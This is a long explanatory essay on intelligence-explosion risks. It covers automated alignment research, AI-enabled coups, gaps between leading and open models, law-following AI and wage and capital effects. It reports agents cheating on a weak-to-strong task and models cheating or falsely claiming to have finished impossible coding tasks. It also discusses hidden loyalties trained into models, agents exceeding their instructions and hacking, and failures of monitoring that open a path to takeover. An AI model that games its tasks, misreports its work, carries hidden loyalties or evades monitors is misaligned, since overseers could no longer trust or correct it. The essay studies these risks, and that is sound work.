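
An intelligence explosion would involve huge numbers of AI agents working together, so it matters whether they would correct one another's misbehaviour. Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. That weakens the hope that they would, though a badly aligned solution to one task is very different from a shared plan to take control.

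Agents have also exceeded their instructions outside experiments, in incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed during 2026.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

Many people at AI companies hope that AI will speed up alignment research as much as everything else. In April 2026, Anthropic tested this idea on the problem of how a weak model can train a stronger one without holding it back, which resembles the problem of humans supervising superintelligence. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

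Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings and code on a forum, and closed 97% of it. The copies did about 800 hours of work in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents chose their own experiments, but people chose the problem and the measure of success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made performance in programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale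 commercial model, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Several agents tried to cheat. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers disqualified results where they found cheating. Limiting how often agents could check their scores didn't help unless the limit was very strict.

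In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to retrain small models to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and power seeking. The agents reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to tests the agents had never seen.

The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which those researchers made proposals. The comparison favored the agents, because their best score came from about 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The retrained models also got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, sometimes by about 12 percentage points, a drop that the experiment's checks could not reliably detect.

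In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours of this work, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The test provides little evidence about whether a model could align a far more capable successor, because the gap in capability was small and the early version had already received some alignment training. However, the basic plan for automated alignment is to repeat small steps like this one.

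### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this plan could fail even if no AI system tried to sabotage it. They think people could end up with research that looked excellent and seemed to show that a new system was safe when it wasn't.

The main concern is research that people are bad at judging. Anyone can check whether code runs, but deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a superintelligence is much harder, and experts may all make the same mistake. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to keep whatever mistakes human reviewers miss. It may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming test" where the model being tested can see it. Some errors are already common. On impossible programming tasks, Claude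 Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

Correct studies can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. For example, suppose ten studies all find a new system safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten missing it would be one in ten billion. But if all ten relied on the same assumption, which had a 5% chance of being false, and would all miss the danger if it were false, the chance would be at least 5%. Studies by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

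Most sciences recover from errors like these. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because people might discover the error only after they had released a dangerous system.

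Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They chose failures that researchers can already measure, so that each method would be scored on a benchmark rather than by a fallible person. They also warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time. Those failures would take much longer to study, so alignment could fall behind capabilities even while it kept improving.

The two experiments therefore show that AI can already help a great deal with known failures, but they don't answer the objection, which is about failures nobody has thought to measure. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two methods for addressing it. Researchers could learn to predict when an AI's skill at tasks people can check will carry over to tasks they can't, or they could break difficult judgements into parts that people can check. Neither method is ready, and an intelligence explosion could begin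 before either one is.

### Conitzer's three levels

Human checking also has a limit that better methods might not remove. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer attended a workshop in October 2026 where his group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks they varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels:

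1. **A stronger version of today's AI.** It hacks computers and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through the connections that already exist.
2. **AI that acts in the physical world by itself.** It might run factories, build robots and send out space probes, but it still reasons in terms that people can understand.
3. **AI that leaves people behind conceptually.** People see the world changing around them but cannot understand what the AI is doing or why.

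Better cybersecurity would help a lot at the first level. At the second level, people could still understand the AI's plans and object to them if they had the time and power.

Human feedback fails at the third level, even if the AI sincerely wants it. Conitzer compares the situation to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk, but it doesn't know what the two countries are, and even after the move it won't understand what happened or what the alternative was. Similarly, people could tell an AI whether they liked its answers to simple questions, but not whether they approved of decisions they couldn't understand. Human ratings would then provide no useful information for alignment training.

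Monitoring might fail too. Conitzer sees hints of the third level in the AI takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In it, the AI begins to think in concepts so different from human ones that safeguards built to detect bad thoughts no longer work.

Conitzer doubts that automated alignment research would solve this. If people hand over all of the research, building the AI that does it would be their last piece of alignment work, and they would have to get it right without knowing which level to prepare for. He thinks such a process would be better than nothing but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

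Nobody knows whether the third level is possible. Some people believe that humans can understand anything, given enough time and a good explanation. Conitzer isn't sure, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp intuitively, even though they can predict the results of experiments. Anthropic seems to expect something milder in its account of recursive self-improvement, which says that drug trials, elections and other slow processes would still set the pace of most people's lives.

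The third level wouldn't guarantee a bad outcome either. A dog can have a good life with an owner whose decisions it will never understand, provided the owner cares about it. Similarly, an AI that learned to care about people before it surpassed them might treat them well. But people would have to give it the right goals beforehand, because afterwards they couldn't recognise or correct a mistake.

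## If the systems obey, would a few people take control?

If developers solve alignment and AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them want, the outcome for everyone else depends on who those people are. Even without hostile goals of its own, an obedient AI will carry out the hostile goals of whoever controls it.

### Why rulers need other people

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, chancellor of Germany. Other civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp had soldiers on the streets but couldn't run the country without these people's cooperation, so he gave up within a week.

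Every ruler depends on people in this way. Somebody has to guard the prisons, collect the taxes and keep the power stations going, and any of these people can refuse, work slowly or change sides. AI systems as good as human experts could do the office work, and with enough drones and robots they could do much of the soldiers' work too. (People could also lose this leverage without anybody seizing power, if employers and governments simply stopped needing them.)

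In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI henchmen" for agents not designed to obey the law. They expect a government staffed largely by such agents to be much more prone to tyranny, because the agents may follow unlawful orders that human officials would refuse. They also cite a February 2025 newspaper report in which an American official watching the government's cost-cutting team described the team's end goal as "replacing the human workforce with machines".

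Disobedience doesn't always protect democracy, though. When Kapp's troops marched on Berlin, army commanders refused to defend the elected government. An AI army that followed the constitution might have stopped the coup in a day. The danger therefore depends on whom the systems obey when an order conflicts with the law.

### How obedient AI could help a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. In one, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Much of this could happen openly and legally, since each replacement might look like a way to save money. The leader could then give orders that the replaced soldiers and officials would have refused.

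Someone with enough influence over an AI system's training might also give it a hidden loyalty to them. The system could then work normally for an army or a ministry until that person needed it. As models increasingly train their successors, a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation to the next, as some unwanted traits already do. Automated research would also leave fewer employees able to notice it.

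The remaining route to control is exclusive access to the strongest models. A few company executives or officials might be able to use millions of AI strategists, hackers and analysts while everyone else had only much weaker systems. Chan and colleagues add that people with privileged or secret access could use AI to persuade key decision-makers one by one, which might make force unnecessary.

These routes can overlap. The head of an AI company might use exclusive access to build a hidden loyalty into a system, then sell it to a government that was automating its army.

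No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument relies on reasoning about what AI would make possible. Most leaders never attempt a coup, and many would not try even if it were easy. But some who now hold back because they expect to fail might try if AI could replace the thousands of accomplices they would otherwise need.

A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. Anyone who seized power this way would have to trust AI systems with weapons and security, and would probably have removed the people best placed to check those systems. If the systems turned out to be less obedient than they seemed, they would already control the country.

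### How speed magnifies a lead

Suppose a rival is three months behind the leading AI developer. If both sped up to ten times today's pace, the rival would still reach each level of AI three months after the leader, but the gap would equal thirty months of progress at today's pace. Anthropic's models took less time than that to go from four-minute tasks to 12-hour ones.

The table shows how a three-month lag becomes a larger gap as AI progress speeds up. The last column gives the number of AI researchers the leader can run for each one the rival can run on the same chips, assuming that software efficiency triples in a year at today's pace.

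| Pace of progress | Rival's lag, in progress at today's pace | Leader's AI researchers for each of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 3 months | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 6 months | 1.7 |
| 5 times | 15 months | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 30 months | 15.6 |

These figures apply once the leader has kept up the faster pace for at least three months. The gap is smaller while progress is still accelerating. In the earlier example, progress takes about 20 months to become ten times faster. Three months before reaching that speed, the leader is moving at only about four times today's pace, so its lead when it gets there is about 19 months of progress at today's pace.

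The gap would be far larger if the rival didn't speed up at all. If the leader made ten years of progress in one year while the rival made only one, the original three-month gap would grow to nine years and three months. This could happen if the rival had too few chips to run a large automated workforce. But a rival that stole the leader's weights could close the whole gap at once.

### Does a lead in AI become power?

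A lead helps someone seize power only if they can act before their rivals catch up. Three months might be enough time to hack into a rival's networks, but not to build a new fleet of warships. A design for a better drone threatens nobody until a factory makes the drones, and the factory needs materials, machine tools and electricity.

History also gives some reason to doubt that a technological lead brings domination. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to take control of the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and bombs cannot govern a conquered country. AI might be able to govern one by running the police and the administration. But several countries now have nuclear weapons, and AI would not protect an invader from those weapons unless it could find or disable them.

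Physical production is much less of an obstacle to taking over a single country. The army, the police and the power grid already exist, so someone planning a coup needs to control them rather than build them. A domestic coup therefore looks more feasible than conquering the world, at least early in an intelligence explosion.

A takeover in one country could still affect people everywhere. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A group that seized control of the American government and the country's AI companies would have a large lead over every other country.

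Rivals might threaten a pre-emptive attack to prevent that. Such threats might deter a government from trying to dominate the others, but they would also give it a reason to hide its progress. Hiding is easier if a company uses its best models only internally and needs few human researchers who might talk. Rivals would then have to guess, and might mistakenly attack a country that had no decisive lead and no plan to get one. Big data centres are hard to hide, which helps rivals estimate a country's computing power but doesn't show them how the country is using it.

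### How far behind are the others?

The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how quickly capabilities spread.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag changes a lot with each release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that drew wide attention when it was released in January 2025, had been 130 days behind.

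The gap looks wider for hacking, one of the abilities most useful for seizing power. In October 2026, the best open model was six to seven months behind closed models, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index from Epoch AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for an open model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier open models.

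Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer gap is probably more accurate.

Having a model's weights also doesn't mean being able to run it. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which put the gap at about 4.4 months. But Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed setup for running it needs at least 64 specialised chips. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, says that most people who hold it can't run it. The best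 open model that fits on a single server scores about ten points lower than the best overall. A government with ten times as many chips as its opponents could also run ten times as many copies of the same model.

### Would the gap hold during an explosion?

At ten times today's pace, a gap that stayed at 93 days could become dangerous without getting any longer on the calendar.

The lag between open and closed models would probably get longer too. Open models can be only three months behind partly because companies release their best models to the public, which lets rivals study them and learn from their outputs. During an explosion, a company might do better by keeping its strongest model private and using it to develop the next one. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so even the current lag could be longer than it looks.

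Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), argues that the long-term prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability, because revenue attracts further investment. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used in August 2026 were open. Yet Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed models took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. If that pattern continued, developers of closed models could buy many more chips for automated research.

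Some evidence suggests that open models are catching up with closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones, but this is unlikely because open models improve partly by copying the leading closed ones. Open developers could still automate their own research and have an intelligence explosion a few months after the leading closed developer. This would preserve some checks on power if the leader needed longer than that to turn its lead into control.

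### Can defence keep up?

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could even make the world more stable in areas where defenders have the advantage. Exclusive access sometimes helps defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 13 large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding flaws in software. A study mentioned in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* found that these companies then disclosed about 120% more flaws, compared with 267 Chinese technology companies that had no access. The gain was only about 40% compared with 26 large companies outside China, so much of the apparent benefit may have come from other differences between the companies.

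Early access gives defenders only a short time to repair their systems. Mediafax also reports on tests by the AI evaluation company Vals, in which models broke into simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of its objectives, and an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved 73%. The restricted model's lead was larger in the harder of the two simulations, where it achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21. Given these results, it is hard to argue that exclusive access gives anyone overwhelming power in hacking today, but we can infer little from them about a model thirty months ahead of its rivals.

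Digital defences also wouldn't do much against a leader who already commands the army. The most important defence against that is making sure that some of the people or systems that receive an illegal order will still refuse it.

### Building refusal back in

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents be designed to refuse illegal orders. The law would place duties directly on AI agents, much like those it places on people, and would require developers to build agents that rigorously obey these duties. An agent would be loyal to the person it worked for, but only within the law. If a president told such agents to arrest the judges of the supreme court, they would refuse, as honest police officers should.

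Giving AI agents legal duties would be an unusual change in law, which has so far given duties to humans, including those who act for a company or a state. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) presents as its central innovation the idea that an AI agent could have such duties without the full rights of a legal person.

Lawyers used to doubt that a machine could follow the law, because programmers would have to translate vague legal language into exact rules. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that today's models can read statutes as written and search for relevant cases, and that future agents could ask a lawyer about hard questions. They accept that courts could also hold an agent's owner or developer responsible for what it does. But immunity often protects governments and officials from lawsuits, and even without immunity, suing the winner of a coup is not realistic.

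The proposal has gaps. Laws can be bad, and rulers can change them. In 1933 the German parliament passed a law that let Hitler's government make laws without it, and agents that followed every new statute would then have helped him. O'Keefe and colleagues partly address this by including core parts of constitutional law among the agents' duties, but constitutions are often ambiguous in the emergencies that a would-be dictator might exploit. Whoever controls an agent's weights could also try to train it to disregard the law.

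Someone would also have to check that the agents follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want this done before agents receive any government power, with tests that include direct instructions to break the law. That is sensible, but a model that has learned to do what scores well might pass every test and still obey an illegal order later. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), who support law-following AI, cautiously call it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

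Developers can help outsiders judge what an AI agent is supposed to do by publishing its specification, a document that sets out how they want it to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments share the specifications of their own AI systems. If an army's specification put the president's orders above the constitution, legislators could object before the army used the system. But a specification describes what developers intend, or are willing to admit to, so it would not expose a hidden loyalty. To find one, independent experts would need to examine the model and how its developers trained it.

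### Who should have access?

Wide access to AI would address the danger of a few people having exclusive access. Forethought suggests spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many groups within each country. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society to have AI good enough to detect, document and challenge others' illegal uses of AI. They also suggest that governments buy AI tools that help their separate branches check one another. A parliament without its own AI would have little chance of supervising a ministry that relied on it.

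Wide access also helps criminals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, an open model, analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It used them to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Open models have helped defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an earlier version of the same model to help defend itself against the OpenAI agents that hacked it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos counters that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can.

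Governments could require companies to let journalists, courts and opposition parties use the strongest models without releasing the weights. This would help attackers less than releasing the weights would. However, a company or government could cut off access at any moment, and during a coup it probably would. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, but those weights would fall further behind the strongest models with every week of an explosion. Even so, a slightly weaker model that nobody can switch off might be more useful for holding powerful people to account than access to the strongest one.

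All these safeguards take time to set up. Chan and colleagues warn that the legal and institutional ones can take years, so starting only once extremely powerful AI exists would be too late.

### Would rule by a few people be bad for everyone else?

A small ruling group wouldn't have to make other people poor. If the world's income grew thirtyfold, as in the earlier example, the rulers could triple everybody else's income and still keep about nine tenths of the total. Even slightly generous rulers might do that. Some would care about other people's welfare, and some might govern better than many people's current governments.

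But the most ruthless candidates have an advantage in a coup, so people who seize power tend to be more ruthless than most. These rulers would not need their subjects, so they would have less reason than past dictators to treat them well, and only the rulers' goodwill would protect everyone else.

Goodwill would also have to last. Suppose, for illustration, that each new ruler has a one-in-ten chance of being terrible. Over ten rulers, the chance of at least one terrible one is about 65%. Democracies choose terrible leaders too, but they can usually vote them out. If medicine kept the first ruler alive for centuries, or AI systems went on enforcing that ruler's wishes after death, there would be fewer new rulers who might turn out to be terrible, but nobody could do anything about it if the first one was.

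Rule by a dozen people might be safer than rule by one, because they could restrain one another. But even if they disagreed about almost everything, they could all refuse to share power with anyone else.

Most people would lose their political influence under any of these arrangements, though their living standards might rise or fall. The loss would be unusually hard to reverse. Dictatorships have often ended when soldiers refused to shoot, officials changed sides or the dictator died. Obedient AI could prevent such refusals and defections, and it might keep the regime in power after the dictator's death.

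## Without a takeover, would most people share the gains?

Suppose AI systems obey their users, nobody uses them to seize power, and elections, courts and competitive markets keep working. Most people could still lose, because most live on wages, and a machine that can do any job limits what an employer will pay a person to do it. Whether they end up poorer depends on how much the economy grows and who receives the income that no longer goes to workers.

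### What sets wages when machines can do the work

Machines have usually made workers more valuable. A driver with a lorry moves far more in a day than a porter on foot, and the lorry is useless without the driver. This holds as long as some important tasks still need people.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as the tasks that only people can do run out. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task a human can. Tasks in the model differ in complexity, and machines can handle more complex ones as technology improves. Each newly automated task pushes workers into the tasks that remain, which lowers wages. Investment pushes wages back up, because extra machines increase demand for the work that still needs people. Wages rise or fall depending on whether investment or automation is faster.

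They simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
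| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, the values used in the simulation imply that pay falls to about 36% of its starting level, even though the economy later grows by 18% a year. Pay falls because an extra worker is then worth only as much as an extra machine, and machines are plentiful. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises these scenarios, adds that automation can cut wages by happening too quickly, even if it never reaches every task. An intelligence explosion is therefore more dangerous for workers than a slow arrival of the same technology.

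Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, sounds more hopeful. He argues that once AI can do all essential work, a worker's wage will settle at the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If replacing an accountant takes $40,000 of compute a year, an employer will pay an accountant up to $40,000 a year. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because chips used for accounting can't design drugs at the same time. Better software needn't lower it either. If an improvement halves the compute needed for every job, employing the accountant saves half as much compute, but each chip produces twice as much, so the saving is worth the same.

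People might keep some jobs entirely to themselves, perhaps in hospitality, crafts or live performance. Restrepo calls this work supplementary, because the economy can keep growing without more of it. Pay for it still can't rise above the cost of replacing the worker with a machine, since employers would then switch.

Restrepo also proves that, under his assumptions, workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before. They could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so employers in a competitive economy would have to pay them at least that much to work elsewhere.

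Restrepo's proof is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two models use different starting points. The earlier economy in Restrepo's proof has no compute, the only kind of machine in his model. Korinek and Suh's model starts with plenty of machines that need workers, and after the collapse workers earn exactly what they could have produced without machines. The wage floor that Restrepo's proof guarantees is therefore much lower than today's wages.

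Even that guarantee fails if the zone has to outbid AI companies for land or energy. Restrepo accepts this, though he expects AI to expand the supply of these resources. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic, finding that when they add a resource nobody can make more of, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even with business as usual. But they also find that automating research raises wages along with every other kind of income, so an explosion that sped up all of science might partly offset the harm to workers.

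### A tiny share of a huge economy

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to people for their work. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In Restrepo's model it falls towards zero, because compute keeps growing while the value of human work stays roughly the same.

His figures give an idea of how long this could take. The world's computers can perform about 10^21 calculations a second, and estimates for one human brain range from 10^16 to 10^18, so eight billion brains are at least 80,000 times as powerful as all the computers. If computing power grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, as AI computing capacity has recently done, it would match that of all human brains in 10 to 13 years and be a hundred times as great about four years later. The labour share would then be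 about 1%, assuming that AI could do all human work and needed as many calculations as a brain to do it.

Workers' total pay is the labour share multiplied by output. If that share falls from 60% to 1%, total pay rises only if output grows more than 60-fold.

| Labour share falls from 60% to | Growth in output that keeps total pay the same | Years needed at 3% growth | Years needed at 18% growth |
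|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2-fold | 23 | 4 |
| 10% | 6-fold | 61 | 11 |
| 1% | 60-fold | 139 | 25 |

Workers would be in most danger if the labour share fell within a few years and output took decades to grow enough to make up for it. Total wages could also hide large differences between workers. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in workers' skills, they find that a shrinking group of superstars could earn ever more while automation made most people's work worth much less.

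### Who would own the machines?

Income that doesn't go to workers goes mostly to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, chips and companies. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world with advanced AI and robots.

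One explanation uses hammers as an example of capital. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when rich people buy more hammers, the return on each hammer falls and the people who can swing them earn more. In this account, that effect has limited inequality for centuries, but it would end once robots can swing the hammers, because owners could then keep adding robots and hammers together without needing more workers.

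Capital is also much less evenly spread than income. In 2023, the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half owned 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Property, usually a home, makes up roughly 50% of the poorer half's wealth, and a modest house can't be used to make robots or chips.

Suppose the poorer half of a country now receives 15% of national income, and that after full automation it receives only 1%, matching its shareholdings. Output would have to grow 15-fold to make these people as well off as before. At 18% growth a year, that would take about 16 years.

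Anybody who did own some capital might do very well. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, capital earns about 40% a year after depreciation once machines do everything. Somebody with $50,000 invested would earn about $20,000 in the first year. They could spend $11,000, reinvest the other $9,000, and spend 18% more each year after that, so that after ten years they would be spending about $58,000 a year. These returns come from a simple model, but if capital produces nearly everything, a modest amount of it could support a good life, and a government could make sure everybody had some.

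But small investors might not get such returns. Trammell and Patel point out that private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and ordinary savers can rarely invest in these companies. The fastest-growing AI businesses may stay private even longer, since they could raise little from people with very little money.

People might also fail to keep what they owned. Landowners were the main owners of capital before the Industrial Revolution, but factories and railways made other people rich. An AI economy would also create new kinds of capital, and AI systems that managed or founded companies would have far more information about them than human investors did. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argued that humans' share of capital would therefore probably fall to roughly zero.

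A falling share needn't make anyone poorer. Suppose people own all wealth at first, and their share drops by a tenth each time total wealth doubles. After six doublings they own 53% of it, but total wealth is 64 times as large, so they have 34 times what they started with. They could still lose everything if whoever held the rest stopped respecting their property. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that the world will go on supporting humanity. Governments could forbid AI systems to own property, but that wouldn't help much if the human owners no longer understood what their companies were doing.

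### What happened in the Industrial Revolution

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of new machines making a country richer before most workers benefited. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
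| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen estimates that labour's share of income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to around half by the middle of the 19th, and returned to its old level by about 1900. New technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Capitalists invested those profits, and once there was enough capital to use the new technology fully, wages began to keep up with output. A bout of automation follows a similar course in Korinek and Suh's model.

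The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputes much of this in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). He corrects the 46% to 39% and finds that labour's share of income changed little, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits took a larger share, but at the expense of landowners. He agrees that workers' living standards rose more slowly than output. This was partly because the goods they made, such as cotton cloth, were getting cheaper faster than the things they bought. The population was also growing unusually fast, which would have cut wages sharply in earlier centuries. Crafts is struck most by how slowly everything grew, and so considers the period a poor precedent for fears about AI.

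If Allen is right, most workers could wait 60 years for a fair share of the gains, longer than a working life. Crafts argues that the machines did workers less harm than people think. In both accounts, wages eventually rose because factories needed people to run them, so neither gives much reason to expect wages to recover once machines can run the factories too.

The landowners' experience is more encouraging for people who would live on capital. Allen finds that land's share of national income fell over the 19th century while real rents slowly rose, so landowners lost much of their importance without becoming poor. But the law still protected them, and the people who overtook them were humans who needed food grown on their land.

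### What if nobody needs people?

Economists usually ask how much income people would have, but gradual disempowerment also threatens people's influence over the institutions that provide it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer these institutions both deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and simply by being needed as workers, customers and taxpayers. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

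Most people could miss out on the gains without anyone intending it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to a faster competitor, and a government that kept human planners might fall behind its rivals. As AI companies grew richer, they could spend more on lobbying against rules that slowed them down, as tobacco companies once did.

The same could happen in culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and were many of their friends, harmful ideas could keep spreading even as they ruined the people who believed them.

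Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Suppose someone spends half their income on housing and energy. If their income triples but those prices rise tenfold, the same home and heating would cost five times their old income, so they would be much poorer even if everything else were free.

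Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about incentives. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then to replace increasingly senior staff. Governments would get less of their revenue from workers and more from AI companies, so they would have less reason to pay for schools, roads and hospitals. The title refers to the resource curse. Countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to have poorer populations and slower growth than their wealth would suggest, and rulers who get their revenue from those resources don't need educated taxpayers.

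The evidence on resource-rich countries is mixed. Drago and Laine quote a comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made the comparison, argue that rulers decide how much to spend on their people based on the threats they see to their own power. If they are right, a ruler with an automated police force might spend less on the people because he would have less to fear from them.

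### Could voters protect themselves?

Norway is the most hopeful example. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country is among the richest and most democratic in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government. They cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil.

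A country that entered an intelligence explosion with strong institutions might do as well as Norway has. But Norwegians pay most of Norway's taxes, staff its hospitals and serve in its army, so its success doesn't show that a democracy can last once the state no longer needs its people.

Pensioners are perhaps a better example. Most do no paid work, yet democratic governments spend enormous sums on them, largely because they vote. This shows that people can have political power without being economically useful. However, pensions also have the support of workers, who can strike and who expect to receive a pension themselves, and of families who would otherwise have to look after their parents.

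Trammell and Patel think that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and because voters tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. They also suggest that people could keep some power by being able to cause damage, even if nobody needed their labour. This is a weak basis for democracy. The reader who doubted that people would keep their capital also pointed out that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. A government that feared its citizens might reduce their number or watch them constantly.

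In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but ignore feedback that could correct them. In his view, people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight back. He thinks even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrived.

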